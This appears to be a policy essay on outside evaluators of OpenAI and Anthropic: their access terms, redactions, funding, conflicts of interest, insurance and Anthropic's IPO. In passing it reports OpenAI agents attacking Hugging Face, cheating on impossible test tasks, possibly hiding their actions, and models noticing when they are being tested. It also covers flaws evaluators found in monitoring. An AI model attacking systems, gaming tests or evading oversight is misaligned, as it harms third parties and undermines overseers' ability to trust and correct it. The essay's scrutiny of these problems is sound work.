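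The flaws in ChatGPT Agent suggest that outsiders can do some things better than the developer. Government testers may know of attacks that a company has never encountered, and a biology specialist may notice that a plausible answer would fail in a laboratory. A developer that was sincerely worried about evaluators' skills would help them improve, for example by giving them longer access, technical support and staff to answer their questions.

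### Limits that a competitor does without

Similar companies set different limits on outside testing, which suggests that concerns about trade secrets and delay did not make every limit unavoidable. Google lets the people who find flaws choose when to publish, while Anthropic and OpenAI require confidentiality. Meta finished its outside tests before most of its staff used the model, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI gives evaluators a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, while Google only switches off the filters around its model. None of the four companies had the most open practice on all three points.

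These comparisons are imperfect because companies have different things to protect. The developer with the most dangerous model has a stronger case for keeping jailbreaks secret, and Meta may have found it easier to wait because the delay affected fewer customers. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers. When one of them insists on a limit that another has dropped, it owes the public a more specific explanation than "security" or "confidentiality".

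Good reasons for secrecy also tend to be temporary. A jailbreak is much safer to describe once the company has fixed it, and a launch date no longer needs protecting after the launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run after a model's release, but need its approval to publish results from before the release, to protect confidential information. It gave no end date for that requirement.

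## The terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in

Between July and November 2026, outside evaluators worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic on terms that differed greatly. Someone who only sends questions to a model needs little from its developer besides an account and enough time. An evaluator who wants to find out what went wrong in an accident, or whether a company follows its own rules, also needs records, employees who will talk, and permission to publish. A company that freely provides one of these can still make the evaluation much less useful by withholding another.

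### Two days at OpenAI that became six

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI and answer seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions the models had, and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had published the day before as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

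The answer to OpenAI's question could help the company, because a badly designed test is a less alarming explanation for agents looking for ways to cheat than a badly trained model. The question was still fair, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

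The agreement excluded three questions that METR's guide covered: how training had produced this behaviour, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not how well OpenAI had supervised them.

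METR had also wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. In this case the investigators couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

The agents had communicated through an improvised message board. The investigators worked from entries on this board and from transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and reasoning. The evidence arrived in stages:

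| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 1.2 million |

After the first visit, the researchers told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

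The researchers then checked how much their transcripts were missing. They took 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could find the sender of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the researchers back and gave them a set that they estimated covered a little over 90%.

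If the researchers had published after the two planned days, they would have relied on transcripts selected by OpenAI that covered less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI had sensibly selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, but only the check revealed how much that search had missed. To its credit, the company confirmed the gap and then filled it. But the researchers made the extra visits at OpenAI's invitation, so a thorough investigation depended on the company's permission.

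METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which were far too long for three people to read. At the team's request, OpenAI also let them use the model up to ten times as fast. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading, though the team noticed no case of this. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later complained that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Refusing payment evidently doesn't make an evaluator independent if it needs the developer's computers and models to do the work. A rival company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would probably not have sent its secrets to a rival.

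### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Nearly everything the researchers had learned was non-public, so OpenAI had close to full control over the text. It seems to have removed less than it was allowed to. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

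METR stated at the front of the report that, apart from the places METR had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good practice for any evaluator because readers can learn whether the removed material mattered without learning what it was.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and this influence is harder to trace. In response, the researchers made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

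Even an evaluator who cares only about safety can feel this pressure. Suppose an evaluator thinks a harsh paragraph has a 10% chance of ending a relationship that would otherwise lead to five more investigations. Including the paragraph would mean losing half an investigation on average, so the evaluator might reasonably leave it out. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether anyone says so or not. A law requiring an outside investigation after every serious incident would remove much of this pressure, because developers could no longer respond to criticism by inviting nobody. Removing the rest would require someone other than the developer to choose the investigator, as in the Gujarat trial.

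Some evidence suggests that METR can criticize developers without losing access. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it said that a survey of how people used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, less than four weeks after METR and Redwood disclosed that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But METR is probably the hardest evaluator to drop, because everyone would notice, so less famous evaluators can't count on the same treatment.

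The monitoring review ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, but its terms were quite different. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' OpenAI devices never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

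These researchers saw more of OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face team did, but had less freedom to discuss them. Some secrecy was reasonable until OpenAI had fixed the flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### The evaluators' letter and the companies' demands

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out the minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, they called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. The two companies had already agreed to much of this in principle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

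In private negotiations, both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. Measures under discussion to stop leaks to rivals included having employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that information the companies consider a crucial secret is sometimes also evidence about a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the companies already used, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

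Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

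These replies contradict the anonymous accounts less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some reports. OpenAI described a right to redact, which could still give it considerable control if it also decides what counts as confidential. The sources may have talked because publicity could strengthen the evaluators' position, but the terms of the Hugging Face report make their account plausible.

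One person told Reuters that Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. The story came out the following week, so its publication can't have caused the change, but reporters' questions might have. The evaluators' letter, public since September, could also have helped.

Companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops, but it has no bearing on whether a company should approve their conclusions.

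Banning evaluators from working for two companies at once would do a lot of harm because there are so few of them. METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI if the ban applied only to individuals. A ban on whole organisations would force METR to choose one company, and nobody at METR could then compare the two from the inside.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level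 access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

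That gives an evaluator hoping for promotion the most reason to please Anthropic while the company still has to approve its report. Anthropic does have a reason to be careful with newcomers, who may misread a result or accidentally publish a secret. But it could weaken this incentive by setting the conditions for promotion in advance, for example two reviews without a leak, so that promotion wouldn't depend on whether it liked the findings.

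Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. Each exclusion is easy to defend, but could also hide something important:

- Customers expect their conversations to stay private. But an evaluator checking whether a safeguard works may need to know which users were exempt from it and what they did. Counts without names might be enough.
- Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers. If lawyers ran the investigation of an accident, a company might claim that much of the record was privileged.
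- Architecture, meaning how the company builds its models, is among its most valuable secrets. But METR reviews Anthropic's claims about how far AI is speeding up its research, and some of the best evidence could be improvements to architecture that AI helped to find.

METR's right to dispute redactions in public should discourage Anthropic from stretching these categories, but readers still couldn't check who was right. An independent referee with access to the full text could settle such disputes, though that would mean trusting one more person with the redacted material.

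Another objection is that the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell seems right about the scale, since three researchers at OpenAI had to hand most of their reading to an AI after a single incident. But six people who can choose where to look could still find serious problems, especially if the company doesn't know where they will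 look next.

The first results don't yet show how much the new access helps. According to METR's list of publications, on 20 October it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and on 5 November a review of the automated research section. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports this way since October 2025. A report on an incident or practice that Anthropic hadn't already written about would be better evidence that embedding lets evaluators find things they would otherwise have missed.

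### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Faculty, which Anthropic had named as an evaluator before METR, has a conflict of interest because its owner, Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture's consultants would find Claude harder to recommend if their subsidiary had published a damning report on it. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators have to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. Whether Accenture meets this condition depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets it. Accenture's income from promoting Anthropic's product isn't a shareholding, and Anthropic might not call it funding, but it gives Accenture a similar interest in Anthropic's success.

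Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report" and that independence and transparency are critical. Faculty's owner, Accenture, has many clients, so it may depend less on Anthropic's goodwill than a small nonprofit that can work with only a few developers. Readers could better judge the conflict of interest if Anthropic and Accenture published how much their promotion deal is worth and whether anyone who works on it has a say over Faculty's evaluations. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Until it decides, the conflict is a reason to read Faculty's terms closely, but there is no report yet that the conflict could have distorted.

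### Three dismissals

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

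Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This fits his belief that the dismissal had to do with evaluators, but a technical contact also has more opportunities than most employees to share something he shouldn't.

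Both versions could be true, because an employee who gives an evaluator a document outside the agreed scope breaks a rule about sensitive information by talking to an evaluator. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, outsiders would need to know what the three had accessed or shared, whether anyone had authorised it, and how the company had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

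Whichever version is correct, employees who saw a colleague lose his job after working with evaluators will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI could have countered this by giving its staff a clear right to speak to evaluators in private. METR had proposed private interviews with staff on 14 October.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took the opposite approach in its first embedded assessments, announced on 16 November. Apollo Research, the evaluator with the most detailed published terms, can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, Boise State Public Radio reports. An unapproved employee therefore could not warn Apollo about a manager without OpenAI being told first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't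 approved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreements at length. (He is the blogger thezvi.) Each assessor has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two also have a preliminary agreement on another review of OpenAI's monitoring.
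- **Transluce** will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he takes as a sign of Goodfire's motives. Refusing that much money does suggest independence, but both companies know that OpenAI might try again.

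Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule about what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI refuses to attest to this, Apollo has to find the gap in the monitoring records, which it may not have agreed access to. If it can't, it may say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

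The attestation rule lets OpenAI keep an employee's true statement out of the report when no other evidence is available, which is when the statement matters most. There is a good case for checking employees' claims before publication, because an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information, but OpenAI could correct mistakes publicly afterward. How much the rule matters will depend on how often OpenAI refuses, and Apollo's right to report each refusal should discourage frequent refusals.

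Other assessors face restrictions too. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

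### Comparing the terms

The table puts the three arrangements side by side.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two days planned, six in the end | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo |
| Systems seen | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Internal systems, with three kinds of information excluded | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
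| Staff contact | Nine researchers, at METR's request | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | For Apollo and Transluce, people approved by OpenAI |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except scope and terms | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information |
| Veto | No separate veto, but a very broad redaction right | None | None over Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can withhold attestation of what staff say |
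| Payment | None; about $400,000 in credits | None to METR | None to METR |
| Other business with the developer | METR also tests OpenAI's models before release | METR also tests Anthropic's models before release | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

The Hugging Face investigation took place before the September pledges, so OpenAI can't have broken them by restricting it. Compared with that investigation, OpenAI's terms had improved in important ways by November. It was offering Apollo months instead of days and a narrower right to redact, although the rules on talking to staff were strict.

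Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. The three excluded categories and the redactions do limit METR, but it reaches its own conclusions and can say when it thinks Anthropic has hidden too much. The terms for SecureBio fall well short of publication "without editorial control". If most of Anthropic's evaluators stay in the lowest tier, METR's access will be an exception, and readers who hear that Anthropic has "embedded evaluators" may overestimate how many can publish freely.

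OpenAI has not yet delivered the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared the arrangement to being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had just lost his job at OpenAI, so he has both a grievance and inside knowledge, but the published terms do offer less access than Altman promised.

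OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. That could well be true of METR's access to the largest training run. But OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord's commitment is only to have an independent auditor or evaluator of a company's controls, which four assessors easily satisfy. OpenAI made a partial success look complete by measuring itself against the easier promise. Mowshowitz still welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to choose credible partners, and he hoped it would lead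 to something better.

California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, which might explain some of OpenAI's caution. Anything an employee told an assessor could have become evidence in the case. Anthropic was under federal investigation when it made its offer, but nobody had alleged that any attack by its models was as large as the one on Hugging Face. The lawsuit is a better reason for OpenAI to restrict conversations about the disputed incidents than about other subjects.

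Neither company's reported terms fully meet the evaluators' own conditions. METR has nearly independent control of its findings at Anthropic, while Apollo has less control of its findings at OpenAI. METR also has broad access at Anthropic, whereas the assessors at OpenAI each see only part of the company. Both companies' terms are weakest on protection from retaliation. The companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them again, which makes the right to publish an unfavourable report less useful to an evaluator that expects to lose future work by doing so.

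## Demand from customers, insurers and investors

Securities law required an outside accountant to audit Anthropic's books before the company could sell shares to the public in November 2026, but it did not require an outside check of the company's models. Customers, insurers and investors could still demand one, because they can refuse to do business with a developer. They already demand some audits, mostly of things that could cost them money.

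### The certificates customers ask for

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the supplier's controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the supplier and check how quickly their access was cut off. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Type 2 reports.

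ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. To meet it, a company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, and correct problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one, and Google's cloud business also has one.

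Neither an ISO audit nor a SOC 2 audit certifies that a model is safe. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen, records the result, and has the responsible executive accept the risk. An ISO auditor could conclude that the process had worked, because the standard sets no limit on how much of this help a model may give. A SOC 2 auditor would focus more on who had access to the record. These audits still help safety somewhat, because controlling access to a company's systems well also makes a model harder to steal.

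Governments set similar conditions. To protect their data, American federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP, which usually involves outside assessors. The US government has also used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions on how a model could be used. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said in February he had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

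A few private customers have enough influence to demand more. Two of them, neither with a long-term contract, provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). They spent an average of over $500 million each, so either could probably get an audit by threatening to leave. But they would probably ask for an audit of reliability, since buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

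### Why insurers would rather exclude AI

Liability insurers have more reason to care about harm to strangers, because their policies pay for it. However, some have tried to avoid covering AI at all, and an insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it doesn't cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that excluded claims involving AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

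Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI, because one flaw in a widely used model can cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a mistake by their chatbot. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw costs all of them $1 million. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It has to keep $1 billion available, and if that costs 8% a year, the businesses must pay about $90 million in annual premiums to cover average claims of $10 million.

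The insurer also doesn't know whether the annual chance of a disaster is 1%. Ten years without a disaster would be 90% likely if the chance were 1% and 99% likely if it were 0.1%. Such a decade is therefore very weak evidence about which figure is right, even though average claims would be ten times higher at 1%. An audit can help by finding flaws that make an accident more likely, but it can't provide the $1 billion.

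Anthropic made the same point about capacity in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophic incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks by October 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would be less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that several of the AI bills use to define a catastrophe.

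Smaller losses are easier to insure, and insurance for them has begun to depend on audits. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which combines an outside audit with repeated technical tests. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, announced insurance for its agents based on the standard. The startup claims that combining standards, audits and insurance will reward safer products. Hartford made a similar argument about boilers and was largely right, but the startup also profits from selling the idea. The claim will be more convincing if certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. The size of the policies matters too, since British insurers sometimes didn't inspect a boiler when they had only £100 at stake.

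AIUC-1 was designed for agents that businesses use or sell. Even if it works well, it won't reveal whether a frontier developer is running a dangerous model internally. Insurance could therefore lead to many audits of AI products while leaving the government to deal with the largest risks.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Of the prospectus's 335 pages, 93 covered risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, had devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its own prospectus to risks, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

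Some of the warnings referred to real incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic also told investors that models may notice when someone is testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. The company had said separately that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week in July.

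thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic still intends to admit embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. This division between the two promises is the same as in Amodei's September plan, so the company didn't abandon its promise about evaluators when it addressed people who wanted a return on their money.

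Investors seem to have needed little reassurance. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above its price range. It raised a record $81.3 billion. The promise of embedded evaluators may have made buyers more confident, but they may also have bought because revenue had grown 47% in one quarter.

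OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead for now because of mounting safety risks. The delay could be a sensible decision to fix the problems first. It also spares OpenAI from having to describe them in a public prospectus.

### Whether a listing rewards assurance or silence

Investors can't see how safe a model is, so the argument that good firms gain by proving their quality should apply to selling shares as well as products. Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Breaking a promise about evaluators also becomes more expensive once a company is listed on a stock exchange, since shareholders could sue if they thought the company had misled them.

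Anthropic's investors have a further reason to want audits of other developers. The company warned that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Nuclear operators founded INPO out of the same fear. A shareholder who cared only about profit could therefore support Anthropic's request for a law that binds its rivals.

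But the fear of lawsuits can also make a company vague. Anthropic named its candour as a risk because people suing the company could use its public statements about the dangers of AI (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A general warning that models may misbehave helps a company defend itself in court but reveals little. An evaluator's report that a particular safeguard failed in March is far more useful to the public, and also to someone suing the company. Going public probably encourages general warnings more than specific findings.

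The prospectus is also limited by its purpose, which is to inform investors. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic considers how AI could harm its shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against the public good and report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. He says its disclosures so far describe effort instead of results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". That statement would be a good place to publish an outside auditor's findings, though Anthropic would have little reason to be frank in it if the company could choose what to include.

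Spending commitments create pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, or more than $1.3 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can afford to wait. Amodei told investors on the first day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

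Public shareholders couldn't easily force him to hurry, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. For the same reason, public shareholders couldn't easily force or stop an audit. They have influence mainly through the share price, which matters to employees who own stock. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell all their shares, and the founders must wait up to a year. Until then, many people inside the company have a reason to want bad news delayed.

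The first test of investors' patience came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing training its next model by at least six weeks. The National reported that the shares were up 8.37% that day, at about $99. That added roughly $100 billion to the company's value, thousands of times the cost of an audit. We can't tell what investors thought of the delay, because Amodei published a legislative plan the same day and shares in other AI companies had been moving too. But the rise makes it hard to argue that investors will always punish a pause. The share price on the day METR publishes a critical report would be a better test of whether they reward outside scrutiny. Both of METR's autumn reviews came out before the shares began trading.

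The listing also gives Anthropic a new reason to want control over when evaluators publish. A finding that could move the share price is inside information until it is public, so the company can reasonably ask evaluators to keep it confidential and not to trade on it. The need for confidentiality justifies agreeing on a publication date, but not changing the finding.

### Who pays the evaluators

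CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but Anthropic's spending commitments for the coming year average about $71 million every nine hours. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. It tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and customers want this information before they buy. Its success shows that investors will fund evaluation, but not that they will fund tests for dangers to people who aren't customers.

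How independent an evaluator is depends partly on who can stop the money:

| Source | Who can stop the money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from one developer | That developer | Faculty at Anthropic |
| Philanthropy | The donors | METR |
| Voluntary pool | Each company, for its own share | The AI Safety Fund, which supports research |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | Fees that fund most of the US nuclear regulator |
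| Taxes | The government | The UK AI Security Institute |

Audits are quickest to arrange when the developer pays the auditor. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work, "given the importance and urgency of this work". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, wants governments to license evaluators to stop them from approving everything to keep their clients. Licensing helps if the government actually withdraws licences from lenient evaluators. In Gujarat, the threat of being struck off didn't stop auditors from inventing pollution readings.

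Philanthropy avoids that problem, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It may also become less independent than it looks. Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity some of their shares, which could now be worth a great deal. An evaluator that accepted these gifts would take no money from Anthropic itself, but its budget could still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

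Koivula and Tlaie's common fund would make evaluators more independent of developers. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would rotate assessors who worked with only one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding, so the nonprofit's independence would need protection from the start.

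The proposed levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI needs a change, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google. Amazon could be charged for a data centre while the developer using it is not. If the levy applied to computing costs instead, Anthropic would owe roughly $35 million on the payments due in the coming year, about half of what METR raised.

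Even a voluntary pooled fund would reduce the pressure on evaluators. If five developers each paid $35 million, one that left in anger would take away a fifth of the money, whereas an evaluator with a single paying client could lose all its income. But the fund couldn't make that developer give the fund's evaluators access without a law or a contract that the developer couldn't easily cancel.

Public money is useful because a government can combine it with legal powers, but it is vulnerable to politics. A government in a dispute with a developer over military contracts may not be a neutral judge of that developer's models. A compulsory levy, with an independent board choosing the evaluators, seems the best of these options because neither a developer nor a president could easily punish an evaluator for one report.

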